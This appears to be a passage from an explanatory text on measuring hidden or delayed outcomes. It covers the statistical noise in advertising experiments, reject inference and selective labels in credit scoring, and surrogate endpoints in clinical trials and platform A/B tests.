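The $1.50 gap from browsing habits in the previous section is one such difference, and targeting creates another. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings a profit of $30. The ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Lewis and Rao calculate that if the people who see it were already 10% more likely to buy, the bias would be 600 times the effect. This is correct only if they mean ten percentage points, which would be a great deal of targeting. If 2% of other people buy anyway and 2.2% of the targeted ones do, the bias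 is 0.2 percentage points, or 12 times the effect, and a campaign that only broke even would appear to return 1,200%. In studies of how schooling affects wages, a classic example of such bias in economics, the bias is typically about an eighth of the effect.

Some firms compared the online purchases of people who had and had not seen an ad. In a 2008 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, the president of the measurement company comScore called this comparison "straightforward" and reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao reply that if ads worked that well, they should have sold for at least ten times as much.

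### Getting more from one experiment

The most common way to reduce the noise is to predict each customer's spending from past purchases and analyse only what the prediction leaves unexplained. Adjusting for past sales removed up to 40% of the variance in Lewis and Rao's data. Even halving the variance shrinks the standard error by only about 29% (√0.5 ≈ 0.71), the same as doubling the number of people in the experiment.

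The gain in precision from adding data about users can also be much smaller. *When Less Is More* analyses an experiment with 3 million Yahoo users who had already bought from a national retailer. The retailer's ads raised sales by 3.6%, a statistically significant effect. Adding demographic data, ad exposure and two years of past purchases to the analysis improved precision by only 5%.

Leaving out sales data that the campaign could not have influenced helped far more. The experiment used control ads, which showed who in the control group would have seen the retailer's ad, so the researchers could drop the half of the data that only added noise. Precision rose by 31%, as much as if the experiment had included 5.3 million users. Replacing paid control ads with ghost ads lets an advertiser run an experiment twice as large on the same budget.

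Berman and Feit (2019), in *Principal Stratification for Advertising Experiments*, reduce the noise by modelling who buys at all. They divide customers into people who would buy with or without the ad, people who would buy only with it, and people who would not buy either way. The ad has no effect on the last group's spending. Nobody can see which group a given customer belongs to, but the groups' sizes can be calculated from the experiment if the ad puts nobody off buying. For example, if 5% of the control group and 6% of the treated group buy, then 5% of customers would buy anyway, 1% would buy only with the ad, and 94% would not buy either way. Berman and Feit then use a statistical model of how much buyers spend to separate the ad's effect from the noise.

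In five experiments with a retailer's catalogues, each with about 140,000 customers, this method cut the variance of the estimated effect by 36% to 57%. The largest reduction is equivalent to running the experiment with 2.3 times as many customers. The method depends on the model of spending being roughly right, and it gives no benefit when the outcome is only whether a customer bought anything.

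Even if an advertiser could combine a free control group, a 50% reduction in noise from using past sales data, and Berman and Feit's best result with no overlap between the gains, the experiment would only be as informative as one about nine times its size. That might be enough for the median experiment to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. A retailer trying to detect a 10% return would typically need an experiment several times larger still.

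Many advertisers also reduce precision by keeping the holdout small, often 5% to 10% of the people in the test, to limit lost sales. In the representative experiment with two million people, a holdout of 10% instead of 50% would lower the t-statistic from 3.30 to 1.98.

Spending more on each person improves an ad experiment more than most statistical refinements do. An ad that costs three times as much must cause three times the sales to earn the same return, while the noise in sales stays about the same. One retailer in Lewis and Rao's sample raised its spending from 11 to 39 cents a person between two campaigns. The second campaign reached fewer than a third as many people, but the standard error of the estimated return fell from 57 to 15 percentage points. But a heavy campaign may go well past the point where further ads are worth their cost, and the firm then learns little from it about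 the return on the lighter campaigns it normally runs.

Measuring sales for longer may make an ad's effect harder to detect. Each extra week adds sales that the ad caused, but also a full week of random variation. Lewis and Rao show that another week lowers the expected t-statistic if the ad's effect that week is less than about half the average weekly effect so far. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, it must raise them by at least 1.75% in the third for that week to be worth including. An advertiser who stops counting earlier gets a clearer estimate, but it leaves out any later sales the ad caused.

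### Pooling many campaigns

A firm that cannot measure the return on one campaign may still learn from the average of many. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) pooled 432 experiments on Google's display network, with 2.2 billion observations. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, by 8%. Only 53 of the 184 experiments that recorded conversions found a statistically significant increase on their own. If none of the ads had worked, about five would have found one by chance.

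This is very strong evidence that display ads change what people do. It doesn't show whether the ads are profitable, because Google gave the researchers no information about the advertisers or their campaigns. The average effect is also a poor guide to any particular campaign. The middle 80% of the estimated effects on conversions ranged from −9% to 83%, although some of that spread is noise. The researchers left out small advertisers because they expected the results to be too imprecise to help those advertisers.

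An advertiser could use the average result of earlier campaigns as a starting estimate and revise it after each new test (a Bayesian approach). Lewis and Rao warn that a single noisy test justifies only a small revision. The estimate for a new campaign will stay close to the old average, even if the new campaign is unusually good or bad.

Google's cheaper lift tests, which use past campaigns in this way, have the same weakness. Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025) states that such a test might once have cost more than $100,000, and that conclusive results now come up to 50% more often. For results with less than 90% confidence, Google asks for 1,000 conversions as well as the $5,000 minimum spend (*About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift*). If these conversions are split evenly between two groups of the same size, the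 measured lift has a standard error of about 6 percentage points from chance alone. The median lift in purchases in the large Facebook experiments was 5%, so a test of this size could not detect it without relying heavily on the older data.

Google also reports a result only when the estimated probability of a positive lift exceeds 50%. This leaves out the least favourable tests, so an advertiser who averages the reported results will overestimate what its ads achieve.

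### Effects large enough to measure

Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms, new products or television ads that ask viewers to order immediately. They argue that large advertisers using standard formats account for most spending, and that many of them sell products whose sales are even more erratic than those of clothes. For a carmaker with 15% of the market, whose customers buy a car every five years, the standard deviation of monthly sales per person is about 20 times the mean.

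The precision of an estimated return depends on how the variation in sales, in dollars, compares with the cost of the ads. One retailer in the sample spent 13 cents a person on ads and sold 56 cents' worth of goods per person during its campaign, with a standard deviation of $12.65. The standard error of its return was 10 percentage points. Another spent 16 cents a person but sold $9.49 worth of goods per person, with a standard deviation of $94, and its standard error was 61 points. A small shop's return may be easier to measure, since even modest spending on ads must raise its sales by a large percentage to pay off, but the shop may have too few potential customers for an experiment.

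New films are an even clearer exception, and the Super Bowl provides a test. Studios buy their ads before anyone knows which teams will play, and the finalists' home cities then have proportionally more viewers. In *Super returns to Super Bowl ads?*, Varian, Stephens-Davidowitz and Smith (2017) used this chance variation to estimate that a $3 million ad brought in about $8.4 million of extra ticket sales on the opening weekend. The effect was visible because the ad's cost is a large fraction of a film's expected revenue. By contrast, they note that a Pepsi ad needs to raise sales only very slightly to be profitable.

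A firm that hopes to find such large effects may do better with many small experiments than with one big one. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, show that the best strategy depends on where the gains come from. Small tests can find rare and unpredictable successes, and a firm that gets most of its gains from these loses little by missing the ordinary improvements. But small tests will miss most of the gains if they come mainly from typical ideas that each help a little.

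## Credit scoring and the applicants who were refused

Lenders can measure outcomes more easily than advertisers can. They make thousands of similar loans, enough of them default to give a useful count, and the loss on a bad loan is large compared with random variation. But they have repayment records only for the applicants they accepted.

### Building a scorecard

A scorecard is a formula that turns a loan application into an estimated probability of default. To build one, a lender takes its old loans, labels each of them good or bad, and looks for characteristics that separate the two. The traditional tool is logistic regression:

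ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default and the x's are characteristics such as income or years in a job. A computer picks the weights (the b's) that fit the old loans best. If self-employment has a weight of 0.7, it roughly doubles the odds of default, because e^0.7 ≈ 2.

The lender then needs a cutoff for p, the probability of default. Suppose a repaid loan of $10,000 earns $600 and a default costs $5,000. Lending is profitable on average as long as p is below 600/5,600, or about 10.7%.

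Lenders define bad loans in different ways. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied Spanish microloans that counted as bad after three consecutive months of delinquency. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) uses a twelve-month default rate, which was 15.2% at a digital lender in southern Europe. With a twelve-month window, a borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as good. A lender can avoid this mistake by waiting for every loan to end, but it must then build its scorecard from old loans, so early indicators such as a missed first payment are tempting.

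### What the records alone can establish

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 600, and 30 of them (5%) default. Its records don't show how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. If the lender had accepted everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3% (30 of 1,000), if all 400 had repaid, to 43% (430 of 1,000), if all 400 had defaulted.

The distance between these worst-case bounds always equals the share of applicants that the lender refused, so more applications don't narrow them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public files of LendingClub, an American online lender, which received 390,644 of the applications in the study's 2012 sample. It made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. The default rate among borrowers was 16%, but the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2.2% to 88.6%.

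Hardly anyone would believe either extreme. A lender that trusts its scorecard at all will assume that the applicants it refused would have defaulted at least as often as those it accepted. In the example, this assumption raises the lower bound from 3% to 5% and leaves the upper bound at 43%. To narrow the range further, the lender has to assume more about the refused applicants or lend to some of them.

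### The price of finding out

Suppose the lender picks 40 of the 400 at random and gives them loans after all. If eight default, the estimated rate for the refused group is 20%, with a rough 95% interval of

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 40) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.12

or 8% to 32%. The estimate for all 1,000 applicants becomes (30 + 80)/1,000, or 11%, with a range of about 6% to 16% instead of 3% to 43%. Forty loans have removed three-quarters of the uncertainty, and the lender did not need a theory of why people default.

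With the profit figures above, the eight defaults cost $40,000 and the 32 repaid loans earn $19,200, so the lender has paid a net $20,800 for the information, or $520 a loan. Halving the width of the interval would take 160 loans and about $83,000. Most of the interval lies above the break-even default rate of 10.7%, so the refused group as a whole probably defaults too often to be worth lending to. Forty loans are too few to show whether some part of the group would have been profitable.

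The same experiment could make money on other terms. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33% for American microloans. If the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, a repaid loan earns $65, a default loses $155, and lending is profitable up to a default rate of about 30%. Forty random loans with eight defaults would then make a profit of $840, and the lender would learn that its refusals had been losing it money.

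Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, recommend approving a small share of rejected applicants. In their experiments with three real-world datasets, approving 2% to 5% of these applicants cost almost nothing and was enough to diagnose how badly a lender's earlier refusals had distorted its model. However, the number of loans matters more than the percentage. For a lender that refuses 100,000 people, 2% means 2,000 loans and a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points at a default rate of 20%. For the lender in the example, 2% means eight loans, from which it would learn very little.

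A lender can reduce the cost by giving applicants just below the cutoff a better chance in the draw and correcting for the unequal chances in the analysis. It then learns most about the people it might realistically accept next year and little about those far below the cutoff.

### Estimating the missing repayments

Reject inference is a set of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. In the usual procedure, as described by the software company MathWorks, an analyst builds a model from the accepted applicants, uses it to infer which refused applicants would have been good or bad borrowers, adds the refused applicants to the data, and builds a new scorecard from the enlarged set. The methods differ mainly in how they make the inference.

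Extrapolation applies the scorecard to the refused applicants without adjustment. This works if accepted and refused people with the same recorded characteristics would default equally often, and if the formula still holds for kinds of people the lender has never accepted. The first condition is plausible when software makes every decision from the recorded data. It fails when a loan officer turns somebody down because of a court judgment that the scorecard does not include. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines cases where the decision-maker had information that the algorithm lacked, and obtains only a range of possible results.

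Extrapolation can also make a lender's refusals look better founded than they are. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian businesses, applied a scorecard built from approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 as high risk, eight as medium and none as low, and the study took this as a sign that the rejections were based on genuine credit risk. But the same lending decisions had determined which applicants the scorecard was built from. Its ratings show that the rejected firms resembled borrowers who did badly, and nobody knows how those firms would have repaid.

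Reweighting uses only the accepted applicants but counts some of them more than once. If the lender accepts one in five self-employed applicants, each self-employed borrower counts as five. The method relies on the same assumption about people with equal characteristics, and it also needs every kind of applicant to have had some chance of a loan. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows how badly reweighting can work, using records from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. The bank accepted 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few unusual borrowers had to represent many refused applicants, and one of them counted as 307 people. After weighting, the 4,000 repayment records contained about as much information as 342 ordinary ones. At LendingClub, some applicants had no chance of a loan. In 2014 it funded nobody with a credit score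 below 662, and about two-thirds of the people it declined scored below that.

With parcelling, the analyst sorts applicants into bands by score and decides how much higher the default rate should be for refused applicants than for accepted ones in the same band. If 10% of the accepted people in a band defaulted, the analyst might assume 15% for the refused ones and randomly label 15 out of every 100 as bad. This can account for things the loan officer knew that are missing from the data, if the analyst guesses the right adjustment. The analyst can't check that guess using the lender's own records.

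Selection models are designed to estimate that adjustment. The version based on the economist James Heckman's work has one equation for acceptance and another for default, and allows their unexplained parts to be correlated. If officers are good at spotting risks that are missing from the data, the correlation will reflect this. The estimate depends on the unexplained parts following a particular distribution, usually the normal one, which can't be fully checked because no one observes whether refused applicants would have defaulted.

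A related approach does without the correlation but needs a characteristic that predicts repayment and had no influence on acceptance. Bücker, who re-examined an earlier study he had co-written on the German bank, argues that a lender with a good scorecard is unlikely to have such a characteristic. A scorecard built to predict default uses every characteristic that helps, so whatever predicts repayment also influences acceptance. The earlier study used the number of months at the current address, which hardly affected the bank's decisions, but Bücker found that it hardly predicted repayment either. In the earlier study's model, the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same characteristics. According to his reanalysis, the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

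He also tried a compromise between worst-case bounds and a full set of assumptions. He assumed that, among existing customers with the same recorded characteristics, good applicants were at most 1.65 times as likely as bad ones to be accepted. Nine of the scorecard's weights had looked statistically significant, but under this fairly mild allowance for hidden information, only the weight for the lowest credit-bureau class was still clearly different from zero.

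Lenders that use loan officers to make decisions can also use differences in the officers' leniency, as Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) did with bail judges in *The Selective Labels Problem*. If two officers each receive 100 randomly assigned applications, the lenient one might approve 80 and the strict one 60. To test a scorecard, the lender removes the 20 borrowers whom the scorecard rates as riskiest from the lenient officer's 80 and counts the defaults among the remaining 60. If there are fewer than among the strict officer's 60, the scorecard is better than the strict officer at choosing the additional 20 to refuse. The lender knows how all 80 loans turned out, so it doesn't have to guess any outcomes. But the comparison doesn't work if officers choose their own cases, and, as with judges, the lender can't use it to learn about people whom every officer refuses. A lender that has automated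 every decision has no officers to compare, but it may be able to compare periods when it used different cutoffs.

### A scorecard that improves only on paper

Many lenders build and test scorecards on accepted applicants alone. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that this can be highly misleading.

Suppose the 400 refused applicants were everyone with heavy debts, whom the old scorecard always refused. Analysts build a new scorecard from the 600 borrowers, none of whom has heavy debts. Among these borrowers, debt does little to separate those who defaulted from those who repaid, so the analysts drop it. Time in the current job separates the two groups much better.

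| | Long time in the job | Short time in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, light debts | 300 people, 5 defaults | 300 people, 25 defaults |
| Refused, heavy debts | 300 people, 60 would default | 100 people, 20 would default |

In a test on the 600 borrowers, the new scorecard places 25 of the 30 defaulters in the riskier half. The old one might place only 16 or 17 there, because it was already used to select these borrowers by their debt, and debt now does little to predict which of them will default. The lender switches to the new scorecard and again makes 600 loans, this time to all the applicants who have been in their jobs a long time, and 65 of them default instead of 30.

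The lender could safely have used the new scorecard only on people the old one would have accepted. Had it done so, it would have made 300 loans, with five defaults. It already knew the outcomes of all 300, so it could use its records as a fair test of stricter lending, but not to predict what would happen if it began lending to people with heavy debts.

Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) found something similar in real data in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. They trained many versions of a scoring model and ranked them by performance on accepted applicants, then by performance on a sample that included people the lender would normally refuse. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so the usual test, on accepted applicants, was useless for choosing among these versions. But the versions differed only in their settings and may have been close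 in quality, which makes any ranking noisy. Two very different scorecards might be easier to tell apart.

The choice of measure can also hide the problem. In the 2026 experiments by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, a lender that looked at accuracy would have concluded that it should never approve rejected applicants as a test. But a measure of how well the model rejected people improved when the lender made these test approvals.

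Tests of fairness have the same weakness. One common standard compares the share of creditworthy applicants that a lender accepts in each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that if a lender calculates these shares using only accepted applicants, it will always find perfect equality, because it accepted 100% of them in every group. Liu and colleagues cite research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the accuracy and fairness of lending algorithms for applicants as a whole.

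### The Monedo experiment

Few researchers have had repayment records for people whom a lender would normally refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues obtained such records for their 2024 paper from Monedo, an online lender that employed several of them at the time. Their data on microloans in Spain cover 39,579 accepted applicants and 18,047 refused ones, with 2,409 characteristics for each. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those loans went bad, compared with 39% of the ordinary accepted loans. The paper puts Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%, which implies that roughly 73% to 84% of loans to the applicants it refused would have gone bad.

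Such a sample is expensive. At the microloan figures above, a lender would lose about $80 per loan on a group in which 66% default, or nearly $160,000 on all 1,967 loans, although Monedo would have made some of these loans anyway.

The researchers used the random sample to check a cheaper method, which they call Bayesian evaluation. It estimates how a new scorecard would perform on all applicants without lending to any more of them:

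1. The lender takes an old score for each refused applicant and reads it as a probability of default.
2. A computer draws an imaginary outcome for each of them. Someone with a probability of 70% defaults in about 70 of 100 draws.
3. It measures the new scorecard's performance on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and the imaginary outcomes of refused ones together.
4. It repeats the draws until the average performance settles.

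Kozodoi and colleagues then compared these estimates with the scorecard's actual performance on the random sample. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a scorecard rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Estimates from accepted applicants alone were off by 0.123 on average, compared with 0.011 for Bayesian evaluation. For the share of bad loans among applicants the new scorecard would accept, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points using accepted applicants alone, 3.2 with reweighting, and 1.3 with Bayesian evaluation.

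This evidence is unusually good because the researchers could check the estimates against real repayments. But it comes from one lender, Monedo, which suited the method. Monedo's software made decisions from recorded data, so the old scores contained a good deal of information about the refused applicants. If a lender's old scores understate the risk of lending to the people it refuses, the imaginary outcomes will understate it too. In simulations, the method became less accurate when hidden information influenced decisions, but it still did better than ignoring refused applicants.

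Using refused applicants to train a better scorecard helped much less. Only four of the nine methods the researchers tried at Monedo ranked better overall than leaving the refused applicants out. Treating them all as bad raised the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 31.4%. The researchers' own method lowered the share from 23.9% to 22.1%. It discards the refused applicants least like any borrower and labels only those whose outcomes a simple model predicts with confidence.

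Kozodoi and colleagues put the gain from Bayesian evaluation at about 8% of profit, but this figure is doubtful. They simulated a lender that uses each evaluation method to decide how many applicants to accept, rather than measuring the gain at Monedo. With average loans of $375, they found an extra $29.27 a loan, which is 8% of the amount lent. On their assumptions, a loan with a 24% chance of default earns only about $12, so an extra $29.27 would more than triple the profit. The paper also gives a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or only about $21 a loan. Better evaluation probably helps a lender choose its cutoff, but the paper does not establish by how much.

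### When the loan's terms change repayment

All of these methods treat repayment as a fixed fact about the applicant that a loan would reveal. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a 2025 commentary, sets out the usual assumption that whether a borrower defaults may depend on the lender's decision to grant the loan, but not on whether a person or a machine made that decision.

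Scorecards often set a loan's interest rate as well, which can affect repayment. A $10,000 loan over three years costs $323 a month at 10% interest and $425 a month at 30%. A borrower who can spare $350 a month will repay the first loan and default on the second. If the scorecard rates her as risky, the lender charges her 30%, she defaults, and the scorecard appears to have been right. Even though the lender granted the loan and recorded the outcome, it cannot observe that she would have repaid at 10%.

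The interest rate also changes who borrows, because people with better offers go elsewhere. So the default rate of eight in 40 among the random borrowers applies only to the terms they received. If a lender charges these borrowers more to recover the cost of its experiment, the default rate it measures will differ from the rate at its usual terms.

In performative prediction, a model's use changes the outcomes it predicts. If a lender sees every outcome, and people do not react too strongly to the model, repeated retraining on fresh data settles on a model that fits the behaviour it produces. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this guarantee can fail when the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. In their example, nine-tenths of the applicants belong to one group and one-tenth to another, and everybody would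 repay. A lender that starts by accepting only the small group sees all of them repay but learns nothing about the large group. Retraining pushes the model as far as possible in favour of the small group, and the lender keeps refusing nine-tenths of the applicants who would repay. This happens even if the model has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

Their remedy is to give each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and train the model for the worst case within it. In a simulated lending market, this method did almost as well as knowing every outcome. It works only if the ranges contain the true probabilities, and the simulation cannot show how strongly interest rates affect defaults on real loans.

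### What a lender's losses reveal

The lender is still in a much better position than a buyer who never sees any outcomes. It can compare a scorecard's predicted defaults with the actual ones, both overall and within each score band, and bank supervisors have long expected lenders to do so. It can even test a claim that the new scorecard safely approves people the old one refused, once it lends to those people and sees whether they default.

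A scorecard that is too lenient produces losses, but when one that is too strict refuses applicants who would have repaid, the lender's accounts don't show the mistake, because these refusals look the same as correct ones. A lender that judges scorecards only by their losses will therefore tend to keep the strict ones.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, used the outcomes of granted loans to audit an American online lending platform. Their data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, all approved and priced by software, and included the monthly repayments and every characteristic that the platform's risk model used. They reasoned that if the platform judged risk correctly and priced its loans to match, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable.

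Default rates alone would have been a poor test. Suppose a lender treats people alike by accepting everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most accepted applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often. Prices that reflect risk should make the profits from the two groups similar.

Returns differed somewhat between groups. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform seemed to be charging Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, and women too much. Its profit targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so it had not meant to earn less from them. Differences in how people shop for loans did not seem to explain the gaps either.

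The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same characteristics. This substitute underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. The platform's prices fit this pattern, because at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. A model that included race and gender removed these errors, but American law forbids lenders to use one. The data contained only estimates of gender, based on first names, and of race, which the platform had inferred from surnames and addresses. Such estimates may make racial gaps look smaller than they are.

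The audit found mispricing that the platform's customers could not have detected, and it found the gaps in profit using little more than repayment records and names. It could not test whether the refusals were fair. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and still pass the audit.

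## Proxies for outcomes that are late or missing

A bank that cannot wait 30 years for a mortgage's repayment record may look at the first year's payments instead. This proxy is good enough for ranking borrowers if people who miss early payments default more often later, but it is a poor test of a new policy. If the bank halves everyone's payments for the first year, fewer borrowers will miss a payment that year, whether or not more of them eventually repay their loans.

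### What a surrogate has to do

Medical researchers often face this problem, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict use of the word surrogate. A measure deserves the name only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. The main condition is then

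P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Among people with the same value of the surrogate S, those who received the treatment and those who did not must have the same chances of each outcome. S must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome Y. *Informed decision‐making* lists two further requirements: S must predict Y, and a treatment that changes S must also change the average risk of Y.

The mortgage proxy fails the main condition. Among borrowers who made every payment in the first year, those whose payments were halved include people who could not have afforded the full amount, so more of them will default later.

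Many early measures predict which patients will do well but not which treatments will help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses cancer trials, gives three reasons. The treatment may affect survival directly, something else may influence both the early measure and survival, or doctors may change a patient's treatment after seeing the early measure.

Researchers can check Prentice's condition only in a trial that also records the true outcome, and by then they no longer need the surrogate for that treatment. For the next treatment, they have to assume the condition still holds.

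### The heart drugs that improved the proxy

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs saved lives. Its investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and then randomized only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the proxy, suppression of extra beats, in every randomized patient.

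After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

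The link between extra beats and death was real, and it may not have weakened. The table uses invented figures to show how a drug can improve the proxy and raise mortality without weakening the correlation.

| | Few extra beats | Many extra beats | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20% of patients, 2% die | 80% of patients, 6% die | 5.2% |
| Drug that only suppresses beats | 80% of patients, 2% die | 20% of patients, 6% die | 2.8% |
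| Drug that also adds 5 points of risk | 80% of patients, 7% die | 20% of patients, 11% die | 7.8% |

In every row, patients with few extra beats have a lower risk of death than patients with many. Counting extra beats alone would not distinguish the two drugs, but a patient with few extra beats has a 7% risk of death on the harmful drug instead of 2%, which violates Prentice's condition.

A proxy can also be missing for the people the treatment harmed. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a small trial of lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats. By the sixth week, nine of the 48 patients on the drug and one of the 47 on placebo had died. Among those still available for a heart recording, two of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo had severe irregularities. The trial's investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia and noted that they had not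 designed the study to evaluate survival.

### Combining several early measures

A single early measure seldom captures a treatment's whole effect. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise later earnings by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics test measures only one of these. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines many early measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method requires an experiment that records the treatment and the early measures, and a second dataset, usually older, that records the early measures and the long-term outcome.

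In the simplest version, a regression on the second dataset determines how much weight each early measure gets. Suppose that in old school records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.3 points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two, the predicted effect on graduation is

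4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points

This equals the true effect under three assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets the treatment in the experiment, or the researchers can adjust for whatever does.
- The early measures together satisfy Prentice's condition.
- People with the same early measures and background have the same long-term prospects in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

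Researchers cannot test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Adding early measures makes Prentice's condition more plausible but does not guarantee it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that the condition can fail even when the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. Suppose people with a lot of free time use an app heavily this week and are still using it next year. A new feature that raises this week's use does not give anyone more free time, so a forecast based on past users' habits will overestimate the feature's effect on next year's use.

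Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme whose long-term results were already known. In the 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to GAIN or a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. In Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, GAIN raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to estimate this effect using only Riverside's early data and the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

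| Early data used | Prediction from the surrogate index | Average effect observed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 24 quarters | 6.4 points | 8.5 points |

The programme's effect faded, so anyone who assumed the effect in the first six quarters would continue would have predicted almost twice the true effect. The index used the same data and came close to the true effect. Its standard error was also about half that of the nine-year experiment (0.6 points instead of 1.2), because the index leaves out variation in later employment that is unrelated to the early record.

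Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the nine-year effect in Riverside, but Athey and colleagues could establish this only because they had the nine-year results. A single quarter would have given a precise but badly wrong estimate. With six quarters, the sample passed a test of Prentice's condition but failed a test of comparability, because people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may still have been good because a gap that is the same for everybody cancels out when treated people are compared with controls. Without Prentice's condition, the data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points.

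Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several experiments, so that someone evaluating a new training programme could use one of them.

### Two weeks, two months and two years

Online platforms routinely use short tests to make decisions about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, which is the short-term effect on the firm's long-term measure. This method did badly in Riverside, but there too it got the sign right, and that may be enough for a firm that only has to decide whether to launch a feature.

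The exceptions involve changes that trade off quality against activity. Facebook switched off some quality rules in its ranking, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, they were less active. Facebook also tried sending only relevant notifications. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

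It is hard to establish how rare such reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues note that published examples probably overstate how common they are, because reversals make interesting reading. But platforms stop tests that look bad early, so they seldom learn whether a bad start would have turned into a good result.

Even when the sign is right, a proxy can miss many improvements. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on a surrogate index with the two-month results of tests at Netflix. Of the changes that would have been approved using the index, 79% also showed a significant gain at two months, but these were only 65% of all the changes with such a gain. If 20 of 200 tests showed a gain, using the index would lead to 13 correct approvals, seven missed gains and three or four wrong approvals. Decisions based on the index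 would still match the two-month decisions in about 95% of the tests, because most changes have no measurable effect. Two months is also short compared with the Facebook experiment.

### Predicting what an experiment would have found

Advertisers learn quickly how much they sold, but not how much they would have sold without the ads. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, train a model on past ad experiments, with each experiment as one training example. The model uses facts about a campaign to predict how many additional conversions, such as purchases or page views, an experiment would have measured per dollar spent. The platform can then apply the model to campaigns that had no control group.

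Some facts about an advertising campaign are known before it runs, such as its budget and intended audience. Others are known only afterward, such as the average result among people in the test group and the number of last-click conversions. Last-click counts are biased, but a model can learn from experiments how far to discount them for each kind of campaign.

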